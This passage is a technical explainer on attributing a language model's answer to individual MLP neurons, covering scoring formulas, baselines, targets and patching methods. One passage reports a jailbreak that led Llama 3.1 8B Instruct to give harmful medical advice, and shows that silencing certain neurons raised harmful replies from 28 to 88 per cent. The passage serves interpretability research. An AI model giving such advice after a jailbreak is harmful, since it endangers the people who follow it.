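# Attributing a single language model answer to individual neurons

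## What it means to credit a neuron for an answer

Neuron attribution estimates how much each neuron, or individual unit, in a neural network contributed to a particular output. For example, when asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model that Meta released in 2024 with openly downloadable weights, answers "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the text alone doesn't show whether the model got from Dallas to Texas and then to the state's capital, or relied on some looser association between two Texan cities.

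The question comes from a 2025 analysis that researchers at the AI company Anthropic published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, using one of the company's own models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) then asked Llama similar questions and looked for the neurons behind "Austin". Crediting a neuron with the answer is a claim about what the model would have output if that neuron had behaved differently. Making that claim precise requires a few facts about how the model computes.

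### From the question to "Austin"

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it produces a score for every token that might come next. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens to choose from, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the series. The 8-billion-parameter version turns each token of the prompt into a list of 4,096 numbers and then revises that list in 32 successive layers. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. There is one at every token position, and each layer adds to it twice:

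r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the residual stream after layer i, a(i) is the output of the layer's attention block, and m(i) is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention moves information between token positions, for instance from "Dallas" to the end of the question. The MLP processes each position separately and contains the neurons.

Llama's MLP is of the gated kind. From the residual stream r at one position, after a rescaling step, it computes

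h = SiLU(W_gate r) ⊙ (W_up r)

m = W_down h

The three W's are weight matrices that stay the same for every prompt, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. SiLU(z) is z·σ(z), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Each of the 14,336 entries in the list h is a neuron, and its value at one token position on one input is that neuron's activation.

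A neuron's activation affects the rest of the model through the neuron's output weights, which form a single column of W_down. The MLP multiplies this column by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so when the activation is negative, the MLP subtracts a multiple of the column. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026), a study of how models store knowledge, therefore identifies a neuron with its column and treats the activation as the column's strength on a given input.

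After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If the model always outputs the most probable token, it outputs "Austin" because that token has the highest logit.

The last quantity needed is the gradient, the rate at which a logit changes as a neuron's activation changes. If raising one neuron's activation by 0.01 raises the logit of "Austin" by 0.02, the gradient of that logit with respect to that activation is 2. The gradient includes indirect effects, because later layers take their input from the residual stream and pass the change on. A single backward pass, which calculates from the output back towards the prompt, gives the gradient for every neuron.

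That economy matters because there are so many candidates. The model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total, and each neuron has a separate activation at every token position. A 20-token question therefore involves about 9.2 million activations, any of which might have contributed to the answer "Austin".

### The score

The most direct way to measure what a neuron contributed to an answer is to ablate it. The researcher sets the neuron's activation to a baseline value, such as zero or its average over many texts, runs the rest of the model as usual, and records how much the target changes. The target is the number the researcher wants to explain, here the logit of "Austin". In an invented example, if the ablation lowers that logit from 18 to 16.5, the neuron contributed 1.5 logits on this question.

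Nobody wants to run the model 9.2 million times to explain one word, so most methods estimate the result of the ablation from the gradient. The simplest formula is

score(ℓ, u, t; x, y) = h × ∂y/∂h

where h is the activation of neuron u in layer ℓ at token position t on input x, and ∂y/∂h is the gradient of the target y at that activation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, a system that writes descriptions of attribution results automatically, use a score of this form with a modified gradient. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, use it with the probability of the correct answer as the target, and they interpret it as a first-order approximation of the drop in that probability if the neuron went to zero. "First-order" is the weak point. The formula assumes that the target goes on changing at its present rate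 all the way from the actual activation down to the baseline, and in a network full of nonlinear steps it often will not.

A positive score means that the neuron raised the target on this input, and a negative score means that it lowered the target. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues often observed neurons that depended on the same words of the prompt but pushed the output in opposite directions.

This per-instance score depends on the neuron, the position, the input and the target, so a statement such as "neuron 8,079 in layer 23 matters" has no definite meaning until the other three are specified. Arora and colleagues give that neuron some of the credit for the answer "Austin". Its activation at "Dallas" differs from its activation at the end of the question, and so does its score, and their analysis treats the neuron at each position as a separate node. If the question is about Chicago instead,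 both the activation and the gradient change. The score also depends on the target. A neuron that raises the logits of all Texan cities equally will score high when the target is the logit of "Austin" and zero when the target is the difference between the logits of "Austin" and "Houston".

### Activations, descriptions and rankings

A neuron can have a high activation but a low score. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses grammatical number to explain the difference. A neuron that activates strongly after "keys" and weakly after "key" distinguishes plural from singular, but it scores high only if the choice of verb also depends on it. The score is the product of the neuron's activation and its gradient, so a small value of either can make the score low. A neuron with an activation of 8 and a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.08, while one with an activation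 of 0.5 and a gradient of 2 scores 1.

The gradient alone is no better. In 2018, Leino and colleagues proposed an early measure of neuron importance called "internal influence". *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) reports that, in a comparison by another group, this measure could give poor results because it ignored the scale of the activations. When a neuron is almost inactive, a steep gradient shows that it could have strongly affected the answer on this input, but it did not.

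A description of a neuron is even less like a score. Descriptions of Llama's neurons are easy to find. The dataset in *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has 32 text snippets for each of the 458,752 neurons of Llama 3 8B, chosen because they activate the neuron strongly. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, released a written description of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They had a language model propose 20 candidates for each neuron and kept the one from which a second model could best predict the neuron's activations. This test measures how well a description predicts where the neuron activates, but not how the neuron affects the output. One neuron in layer 30 has a description about words ending in "un", so a reader looking for geography would pass over it, yet Arora and colleagues place it in the small group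 that pushes the model towards "Austin".

Descriptions based on strongly activating snippets also encourage the reader to look only at the words right around the token where the neuron activates, a problem *ADAG* calls locality bias. Arora and colleagues picked 128 neurons at random from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, collected the 20 passages that activated each one most, and measured how much of the activation came from nearby tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. Neurons also affect predictions later in the text. More than half of the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a predicted token was at an earlier position. A description may still be the best available clue to what a high-scoring neuron is doing, but it summarizes when the neuron tends to activate across many texts, while the score measures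 its contribution to one answer.

Rankings of neurons over a whole dataset are harder to distinguish from per-instance scores, because they are usually calculated from those scores. Onami and colleagues score every neuron on every training example of a task, such as a set of legal exam questions, then average the scores for each neuron and select the top 0.5 per cent. The selected neurons matter for the task as a whole, but they may not be the ones that matter most for any particular question. A neuron that scores 5 on one question and 0 on ninety-nine others averages 0.05, which ranks it below a neuron that scores 0.1 on all hundred, though it may be the most important neuron in the model for that one question. A neuron that scores +1 on half of the questions and −1 on the other half averages zero and drops out of the ranking.

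### Uses, and an old objection

Scores for a single answer are most useful when the answer is surprising. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues examined a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training) that led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice. They traced the advice to particular groups of neurons and could change the model's behaviour by intervening on them. An auditor with only the transcript would know that the model had failed but have little idea where in the model the failure arose.

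Neuron scores can also help researchers find intermediate steps that the model never puts into words. Input attribution, an older method that scores the words of the prompt, does not reveal these steps. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes from a university research group, explains that input attribution shows what the model used but not how the model processed it. For the Dallas question, it might give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital", as most readers would guess, but it would not show whether anything inside the model represented Texas. Neuron scores can at least point to candidates, which also gives researchers places to intervene. Arora and colleagues could make the model name the state instead of the capital on most of their questions by scaling the activation of neuron 8,079 in layer 23.

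For a long time, though, most researchers thought neurons were the wrong thing to score. The concepts a network uses need not match its individual neurons, as Paul Smolensky pointed out in 1986, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, consider polysemanticity widespread enough to be a fundamental obstacle to interpreting neurons. A polysemantic neuron has an activation and a gradient like any other, so its attribution score can still be computed, but the score is harder to interpret. If a neuron responds to both Texan place names and the endings of certain verbs, a high score on the Dallas question does not by itself reveal which of these was involved. A model may also spread one concept over many neurons, so that each receives a small share of the credit and none stands out.

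The usual remedy has been to replace neurons with units that an algorithm learns. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that takes a list of numbers x from inside the language model and re-expresses it as a longer list of features,

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

where W_enc, b_pre and b_enc are learned and g is a simple nonlinearity. Training pushes the SAE to reconstruct x from f while keeping most of the features at zero on any given input, in the hope that each remaining feature will stand for one thing. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe SAE features as potentially easier to interpret than neurons, and their title hints at the price: an SAE can have millions of features, far too many for people to examine by hand.

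Learned units have other drawbacks. A neuron is part of the model itself, but an SAE never reconstructs the model's original numbers exactly, so part of the computation ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret. A single concept may also split into several narrower features. The Anthropic researchers who first analysed the Dallas question used a related kind of learned unit, and they acknowledge on the Transformer Circuits Thread that the "replacement model" they built from it captures the original only incompletely and imperfectly.

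Arora and colleagues argue that researchers also gave up on neurons too early. One influential comparison selected neurons by activation alone, the mistake described above, even though it used gradient-based scores for learned features. When Arora and colleagues selected neurons by attribution score on a test of subject-verb agreement, they needed about as few neurons as SAE features to reproduce the model's behaviour. The result comes from one model on short template sentences, with some support from arithmetic problems in two other models. It is reason enough to score neurons, but it doesn't show that they are easy to interpret.

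### Origins

Researchers first used attribution to score a network's inputs. In 2017 Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients, which divides a network's prediction among the parts of its input, such as the pixels of an image. Shrikumar and colleagues remarked in 2018 that many methods of that period could also score hidden neurons but had rarely been used to do so. That year Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan extended integrated gradients to hidden units, calling the result conductance. Shrikumar and colleagues found a way to calculate the same quantity with less computation and tried it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In 2021 Dai and colleagues adapted the approach to language models. They applied it to the MLP layers of a transformer, the architecture behind Llama and almost every other current language model, to look for "knowledge neurons" that store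 facts. They then suppressed or amplified the neurons they had found to see whether the model's expression of those facts changed accordingly. Onami and colleagues describe this sequence of scoring the neurons, selecting the highest and intervening on them as the template for much of the later work, including searches for neurons tied to social bias, to particular languages and to culture. Their own study follows the same sequence but omits the integration, because running the model several times for every example takes a lot of computation when the aim is to score every neuron in a model with billions of parameters.

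## Choosing the target, the comparison and the units

Onami and colleagues scored neurons by their contribution to the probability of the correct answer, and compared each activation with zero. Someone who explained a logit instead, or compared the prompt with a slightly different one, could get a different list of neurons for the same model and question. Before using the formula h × ∂y/∂h, a researcher has to decide what y is, what to compare h with, which of the MLP's internal values to treat as units, and how to handle the token positions in the prompt and the answer.

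### The target

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. A logit can therefore rise without making its token more likely.

For simplicity, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 18 for "Austin", 16 for "Houston" and 15 for "Dallas". "Austin" then has a probability of 84 per cent. The table shows how much each of three invented neurons contributes to each possible target, calculated by removing the neuron's effect and taking the difference.

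| What the neuron does | Logit of "Austin" | "Austin" minus "Houston" | Sum of the logits | Log probability of "Austin" | Probability of "Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all three logits by 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises only "Austin" by 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Lowers only "Houston" by 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

When the target is the single logit, the first neuron, which has no influence on which token the model outputs, scores as high as the second. The third scores zero, although the probability of "Austin" would fall by 24 percentage points without it. The logit difference scores all three correctly, provided that "Houston" is the alternative the researcher cares about.

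Sometimes the rival is obvious, as in the subject-verb agreement test where Arora and colleagues subtract the logit of the wrong verb form from the logit of the correct one, for instance "are" minus "is". The Dallas question has several possible rivals, and each should favour different neurons. "Austin" minus "Sacramento" favours neurons that distinguish Texas from California, while "Austin" minus "Texas" favours neurons that make the model name a capital instead of a state.

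The log probability avoids the choice by taking in every rival at once. Its gradient is a weighted sum of logit differences,

∂ log p(Austin)/∂h = Σ_j p(j) × ∂(z_Austin − z_j)/∂h

in which each rival counts in proportion to its probability. The drawback appears when the model is confident, because the rivals' probabilities are then tiny and so is the gradient. The second neuron in the table really contributes 0.43 to the log probability, but gradient times activation estimates 1.5 × (0.114 + 0.042), or about 0.23. On the actual Dallas question, Arora and colleagues measured a probability of 96.5 per cent for "Austin" in *ADAG*. At that level the estimate for a neuron that raises only "Austin" by 1.5 would fall to 0.05, against a true contribution of about 0.11. If every score for a confident answer is very small, this is a likely reason.

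Using the probability p as the target instead of the log probability doesn't change the ranking of neurons on a single input, because the gradient of p is the gradient of the log probability multiplied by p. Averaging over many inputs can make the two rankings differ, because the factor p gives more weight to answers the model gives a high probability.

For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues followed the Anthropic researchers in using another target, the sum of the logits of the five most probable next tokens. They kept the 257 neurons whose scores reached 0.5 per cent of that total. This target requires no rival answer and picks up neurons that support any plausible answer. But it counts raising "Texas" as much as raising "Austin", and a neuron that raised "Austin" by 1.5 while lowering "Texas" by 1.5 would score zero. The sum is reasonable for a first search, though explaining why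 "Austin" won also requires each neuron's contribution to the separate logits, which *ADAG* calculates in a later step.

One sign of too broad a target is that the same neurons appear for every question. Arora and colleagues found 12 neurons in their results for every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons were always active and seemed to carry no information about the task, so the researchers removed them by hand. The target may not have been the only cause, since an always-active neuron also scores highly when the comparison is with zero.

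### The comparison

With a zero baseline, the score estimates what would happen if the neuron contributed nothing at all. This suits the question "why this answer at all?" For the question "why this answer rather than that one?", a counterfactual input x′ is usually better. The score becomes

(h(x) − h(x′)) × ∂y/∂h

where h(x) is the activation on the real input and h(x′) the activation on the changed one.

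The agreement test supplies such pairs. After "The parents" the verb should be "are", and after "The parent" it should be "is". Suppose that one neuron has an activation of 3.0 on the plural and 2.8 on the singular, that another has 1.0 and −1.0, and that both have a gradient of 0.5 on "are" minus "is". The first neuron scores 1.5 and the second 0.5 when the comparison is an activation of zero. They score 0.1 and 1.0 when the comparison is the singular sentence. The first neuron pushes towards "are" almost regardless of the subject, so it can't explain why the model's choice of verb changes with the subject.

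Both calculations used the difference between the two verbs' scores as the target. That difference still includes any contribution a neuron makes in favor of one verb regardless of the input, and only comparing with the second input removes it.

A counterfactual baseline can also give credit to an inactive neuron. If a neuron that promotes "is" has an activation of 2 on "The parent" and 0 on "The parents", its score on the plural sentence is 0 against a zero baseline. With a gradient of −0.5, its score against the singular sentence is (0 − 2) × (−0.5) = 1, because its inactivity helped make "are" the answer.

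The average baseline lies in between, and its meaning depends on which texts are averaged. Over an equal mix of singular and plural sentences, the averages for the first two neurons would be 2.9 and 0, which gives scores of 0.05 and 0.5. These are half the counterfactual scores, so the two neurons rank the same. With an average over ordinary web text, the scores would also reflect whatever is unusual about the prompt, including that it is a short sentence about parents.

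A good counterfactual changes the answer and as little else as possible. If a dozen words have changed, high scores may reflect any of them. In "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete", so the benchmark changes that noun to "athletes" and leaves "managers" alone. The two sentences should also split into the same number of tokens, or the activations at each position no longer correspond. It is worth running the model on the changed input first, because if the answer stays the same, the pair can't be used to explain a change of answer.

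The explanation leaves out whatever the two prompts have in common. Replacing "Dallas" with "Chicago" should reveal neurons that represent Texas, but neurons that make the model name a capital are probably about as active for both cities and would score close to zero. To find the neurons behind both steps of the reasoning, a researcher needs either a second pair that includes a question asking for the state itself, or a zero baseline.

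Arora and colleagues give a more practical reason for using zero, which is that real text doesn't come in pairs, and for many interesting behaviours nobody has a hypothesis precise enough to construct them. But replacing a neuron's value with zero may put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. When they scored neurons against zero, they therefore ran their main tests with the omitted neurons set to their averages. Repeating the tests with zeros gave the same overall pattern. The values used for scoring and testing need not match, but readers need to know both.

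Bau Lab warns in its notes on scoring input words that the choice of baseline can change scores dramatically, and it tells students to always justify their choice. The invented neurons above switched ranks only because the baseline changed.

### The units

Some earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features scored the entries of m, the MLP's output, instead of the entries of h, the activations just before the down-projection. Both contain the same information about what the MLP adds to the residual stream, but the credit is distributed very differently across their entries.

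The nonlinearity acts on each entry of h separately. For example, a simplified nonlinearity that turns negative numbers into zero changes the pair (3, −1) into (3, 0). The original pair can also be described by its sum, 2, and its difference, 4. The nonlinearity leaves those two numbers unchanged, and converting them back gives (3, −1). The result depends on which numbers the nonlinearity acts on, so the individual entries of h have a role in the computation that other combinations of them do not. Researchers call this a privileged basis.

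Nothing comparable singles out the entries of m. Each entry is a weighted sum of all the layer's activations, and later layers read the result through further weight matrices. Rotating the whole residual stream, and adjusting the matrices that write to it and read from it, could change the value of every entry while leaving the model's behaviour exactly the same. Scoring the entries also splits a single neuron's credit among them. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and an output column of (1, 1), its output is (2, 2), and its credit is split between two entries. In Llama the column has 4,096 numbers, so the credit can be split among up to 4,096 entries.

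Arora and colleagues offer this argument as a hypothesis for why activations gave them circuits about a hundred times smaller than outputs did. The distribution of their scores fits the hypothesis. Scores for activations were more widely spread, with more extreme values, so fewer activations accounted for the same total effect. The highest-scoring activations were spread through the model's layers, while the highest-scoring outputs were concentrated in the last two. These results are a reason to choose activations as the units, though they don't prove that the privileged basis is the cause.

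Even within the MLP, studies differ over what they count as a neuron. In a gated MLP, each activation h is the product of a gate value, after SiLU, and an up-projection value. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) scores the up-projection value. With a zero baseline, this is mathematically equivalent to scoring h, because h is proportional to the up-projection value and setting either to zero removes the neuron's contribution.

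Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, score the gate projection, reasoning that the gate determines how much gets through. This choice can change the sign of a score. The slope of SiLU is negative for inputs below about −1.3, so for a gate value of −2 before SiLU, an up-projection value of 1 and a gradient of 1 at h, the activation's score is −0.24 while the gate value's score is +0.18, even though setting either to zero would have the same effect on the model. Anyone comparing lists of neurons from two studies should check which value each study scored before concluding that the models differ.

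### The token position

Every neuron has a separate score at each token. For the last layer, it is enough to look at the last token, where the model produces its answer, because no attention follows that layer's MLP and a neuron there can affect the next token only from that position. Neurons in earlier layers can also affect the answer from earlier tokens, because attention in later layers may carry their output forward.

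This matters most in early layers. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues found that the strongest first-layer contributor was usually at an earlier token than the one where the model made its prediction, and that the distances were generally smaller in late layers. They used 100 web documents, each cut to 128 tokens, so the distances could be greater in longer prompts.

The researchers found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. They left out the token that marks the beginning of the text, so they measured how much of the remaining activation the eight tokens explain, not how much of the whole. In later layers, the omitted token received most of the attribution. The researchers tentatively connect this with attention sinks, the concentration of attention on a first token that carries little information.

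In the agreement test, scoring only the last position shows which neurons push the model towards "have", but not where the model registered that the subject was plural. For sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", Arora and colleagues list the neurons with the highest average scores at each word. Neuron 4,140 in layer 17, which activates on plural nouns in several languages, scores 0.112 at "secretaries" and 0.039 at "near", but is not listed for "cars". Neuron 12,056 in layer 19 scores 0.151, 0.037 and 0.091 at the three words. At "cars" alone, it would rank below more than twenty others, most of them in late layers and related to the form of the coming verb.

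Yamamoto and colleagues instead take each neuron's maximum score over all positions, which for neuron 12,056 would be 0.151. This finds neurons wherever they act, but it discards the location and tends to hide negative effects. A neuron with +0.2 at one word and −0.9 at another would get +0.2, although silencing it throughout the prompt would probably raise the target. Longer prompts also give every neuron more chances of a high maximum. Adding the scores, as Arora and colleagues do for arithmetic questions, estimates the effect of silencing the neuron at all positions together and would give −0.7 in the example above. There is seldom a reason to merge the positions before looking at them separately when explaining a single answer.

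### Answers longer than one token

So far the answer has been a single token. To get one, Arora and colleagues began the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the next token would be the name of the city. Without this prefix, a chat model might start with "The capital of", and the neurons' scores for the first token would measure their contributions to the word "The".

A longer answer can be scored as a whole. Yamamoto and colleagues define their target as the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated with the preceding tokens in place. They apply it to multiple-choice questions, though, where the output is short. For long answers the product becomes very small. Fifty tokens at 80 per cent each give about 0.000014. The log probability avoids this by turning the product into a sum, but the sum gives the most weight to the tokens to which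 the model gave the lowest probability. Suppose the model gives "The" a probability of 40 per cent at the start of its reply and "Austin" 97 per cent at the end. The gradient with respect to the token's own logit is then 0.6 for "The" and 0.03 for "Austin", so much of the explanation would concern a choice of phrasing.

Another option is to score only the decisive token, such as "Austin", or "all" in advice to take all five pills at once. The researcher puts the preceding part of the reply into the prompt. This gives a clear target, but it treats the earlier words as given. If the model had already written "I would recommend taking", the neurons that led it to recommend the pills acted on earlier predictions and may not show up.

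For the harmful medical advice in *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues scored the last token of the prompt, before the model had written a word. Silencing one group of 13 neurons found this way raised the share of harmful replies from 28 to 88 per cent, though about a fifth of the replies also became incoherent. Silencing another group stopped the harmful replies entirely, but the researchers think that this group serves general instruction-following and has little to do with medicine. This target is likely to pick out such neurons because the start of almost any reply depends on them.

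Chen and colleagues replace the long answer with a letter. They turn the question into a multiple-choice one, take the wrong options from answers to other questions in the same field, and tell the model to reply with the letter of the correct option. The target is then the probability of one token, however long the answer behind it. The drawback is that the letter itself needs neurons. To reduce their influence, the researchers shuffle the options and add up integrated-gradients scores over three versions of the prompt. They then multiply each neuron's score by

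log(number of questions / (number of questions for which the neuron scores high + 1))

With 552 questions and natural logarithms, a neuron gets a weight of 5.6 if it scores high for one question and 1.0 if it scores high for 200. Finally, they remove "common neurons", which score high for more than 30 per cent of the questions. These include one neuron in the last layer of Llama 2 7B that promotes the letter "B" and another that promotes "C", along with neurons for punctuation and the names of months. About 13 to 15 neurons remain per question.

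On questions in six languages, with common neurons filtered out, doubling the activations of the selected neurons changed the probability of the correct answer 41 times as much for the question they came from as for unrelated questions. With the common neurons left in, the ratio was 10. On school subjects such as biology and physics, the ratios were much lower, 4.4 and 2.8. Because of the weighting, a neuron's final score for one question depends on which other questions are in the dataset, so it is no longer purely a per-instance score.

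Yamamoto and colleagues address the same contamination with a control prompt. They delete the question, keep the options and the format instructions, score the neurons again and subtract these scores from the original ones. This is easier to adapt to a single answer because it needs only one extra prompt.

Even with both corrections, choosing the right answer from four options is a different task from composing it, and neurons that determine the content or order of a written explanation have no part in producing a "B". Chen and colleagues also tested the neurons they identified on multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show whether the same neurons matter when the model writes the answer out.

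## Calculating the scores

Researchers who agree on the target, the baseline and the units can still get different scores, because there are several ways to calculate them. A small invented network shows how. Two neurons with activations h1 and h2 feed a third neuron in a later layer. The third neuron's activation k is the sum of the other two, up to a maximum of 1, and it adds twice its activation to the target y:

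k = min(h1 + h2, 1)

y = 2k = 2 × min(h1 + h2, 1)

On this input, h1 and h2 are both 1, and both baselines are zero. h1 and h2 sum to 2, the cap reduces the sum to 1, and the target is 2. Either neuron alone would have produced the full output, so it isn't obvious how much credit each should get. SiLU has no upper limit, but other parts of a transformer level off like this. For example, an attention weight can never exceed 1.

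### Ablation and patching

The exact method is ablation, which changes one activation and reruns the model:

effect(u) = y(h) − y(h with h_u replaced by b_u)

h stands for all the activations in the normal run, and b_u is the baseline for neuron u. If b_u comes from a counterfactual input, researchers call the method activation patching. It takes one extra run to record the counterfactual activations. The result is a total effect, because every later layer responds to the change.

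With this formula, a neuron that supports the answer has a positive effect. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study of faster substitutes for patching, subtracts in the other order, so the same neuron has a negative effect. The study then takes absolute values, which hides the difference, but anyone combining code from two projects should check the sign.

In the example, removing h1 leaves a sum of 1, so the target stays at 2 and the effect is 0. Removing only h2 also has an effect of 0. Removing both lowers the target to 0, an effect of 2. The two zeros are accurate, since the output would have been the same if either neuron alone had been inactive. However, it would be wrong to conclude that neither neuron mattered, and this mistake is a risk in any model whose neurons can substitute for one another.

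Another method starts from the baseline and restores one activation at a time. With both neurons at zero, restoring either one raises the target from 0 to 2, so each gets a score of 2 and the scores add up to 4. Kramár and colleagues call removal "noising" and describe it as a test of whether an activation is necessary. They call restoration "denoising" and describe it as a test of whether an activation is sufficient. Researchers call both methods patching, so readers need to know which one was used to interpret a table of patching effects.

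Calculating the scores takes one forward pass per activation. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, processes a 1,024-token prompt.

Changing many activations at once can save passes. In subset sampling, Kramár and colleagues patch a random set of neurons and repeat this with new sets. They estimate a neuron's effect as the average effect of the sets that contain it minus the average effect of the sets that don't. This approximates the one-at-a-time effect if the effects of different neurons add up. In the example they don't, and the estimate depends on the size of the sets. If each neuron has a 50 per cent chance of being in a set, half of the sets that contain h1 also contain h2 and have an effect of 2. The other half have no effect, so h1 gets a score of 1. With a 1 per cent chance, it gets 0.02.

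### Gradient times activation

The gradient formula treats the ablation as a short step along a straight line. Let f(t) be the target when the neuron's activation is b + t(h − b) and the model recalculates everything after it. Then f(1) is the normal run and f(0) is the ablation. A Taylor expansion around the normal run gives

f(1) − f(0) = f′(1) − ½ f″(1) + …

The left side is the exact effect. The first term on the right is (h − b) × ∂y/∂h, and dropping all the others leaves

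score(u) = (h_u − b_u) × ∂y/∂h_u

The score from the earlier sections is usually called attribution patching when the baseline is counterfactual, a name Neel Nanda gave it in 2022. Calculating it for all the neurons takes one forward pass and one backward pass in total, and a counterfactual baseline adds a second forward pass.

In the example, the sum h1 + h2 is above the cap. A small change in either activation doesn't alter the target, so both gradients are 0 and so are both scores. These scores match the results of ablating each neuron alone, so the approximation is accurate here and the problem is changing only one neuron at a time. The approximation itself fails if h1 is 2 and h2 is 0. Ablating h1 would then lower the target from 2 to 0, but the gradient at h1 is still 0, so h1 gets a score of 0 even though it is responsible for the whole output.

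This is saturation, one of two failures that Kramár and colleagues describe. It occurs when the function from a neuron's activation to the target is flat at the actual activation but not all the way to the baseline. The worst cases they found were attention queries and keys, which go straight into a softmax. Neurons are less susceptible, especially when measured after the MLP's nonlinearity. Patching a neuron before or after the nonlinearity has the same effect on the model, but the target is closer to linear in the value after it, so they measure neurons there.

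The other failure occurs when a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron directly raises the target by 2.0 but also activates a later layer that lowers it by 1.8, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true effect, and the neuron drops far down the list.

Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It adds up the absolute scores and divides by the number of layers minus one. For the neuron above, in a model with 32 layers, blocking the layer that opposes it gives 2.0, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and each of the other 30 passes gives 0.02. The final score is 2.6 / 31, or about 0.08, which is still too low but four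 times the original estimate. The method needs 32 backward passes instead of one, and it discards the sign of the score.

Kramár and colleagues tested this on Pythia 12B, an openly available model, with a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in and a counterfactual about Beijing. Among the neurons that the plain gradient had missed most badly and GradDrop recovered, one had a direct effect 5 times its total effect and another 12 times, which is what cancellation would produce. A third had no direct effect. Which neurons had cancelling effects depended on the prompts, so GradDrop was less useful when averaging over many pairs. Averaging isn't an option when explaining a single answer, and Kramár and colleagues recommend the corrected method for single pairs.

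The first term that the formula drops, ½ f″(1), depends on how the gradient itself changes as the activation changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, attribute most of the error to this term, and they find that it comes from the network downstream of a component. The curvature of the component's own activation function was 2 to 66 times smaller than that of the whole network, with almost no correlation between the two. Using it as a correction produced errors above 750 per cent, worse than leaving the scores alone. For a single neuron, their test of whether to trust a score is

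R = |½ (h − b)² × ∂²y/∂h²| / |(h − b) × ∂y/∂h|

R is called a reliability score, although a high value means the attribution score is less reliable. For example, if the target is h², with h = 1 and a baseline of zero, gradient times activation gives 2, but the true effect is 1. The second-order term is 1, so R is 0.5, and subtracting the term from the attribution score gives the exact answer. When R is close to 1, the omitted term is about as large as the attribution score, and including it could reverse the score's sign.

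For neurons, Zhang and Wang's analysis is more useful for understanding the error than for removing it. The correction they describe takes one forward and two backward passes for each component, so calculating it one neuron at a time takes more computation than exact ablation, which needs only a single forward pass per neuron. It also would not help with the saturated neuron in the example, where the second derivative is also 0. The smooth functions in a real transformer are never perfectly flat, but they can be nearly flat.

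The size of the error depends on the task. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched neurons in three MLP layers of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 14,336 neurons per layer. Starting with the highest-scoring neurons in each layer, they replaced gradient scores with exact effects until the summed error fell to 1 per cent of the summed effects. This took 32 exact measurements per layer for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for completing sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" with the right name, and 5,664 for factual questions.

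Zhang and colleagues also found a correction that takes less computing time. On a single prompt, many of the errors have the same sign, so a few of them can be used to estimate the rest roughly. The method exactly measures a small sample of neurons, drawn evenly from high and low scores, and adds the sample's median error to every unmeasured score. The remaining measurements go to the neurons with the highest scores. With 256 measurements per layer, the average error on Gemma was 17 to 26 per cent lower than when they used the same computing time to measure only the highest-scoring neurons. The sample has to be representative. When they took the median error from the highest-scoring neurons instead, the results got worse in eight of nine settings.

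However, both approaches found the ten largest effects almost perfectly, so the correction matters mainly when adding up thousands of small scores. To explain one answer, it is usually enough to rank the neurons by the absolute value of their gradient scores and then ablate the top few hundred individually. This exposes neurons that scored too high but misses those that scored too low to be ablated. To check for these, Kramár and colleagues set the top neurons aside and apply subset sampling to the rest, which gives an upper bound on the effect of any neuron left out, at a chosen confidence level.

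### Integrated gradients and conductance

Saturation is a problem because the gradient comes from a single point. Integrated gradients takes it at n points on the way from the baseline to the actual activation and averages:

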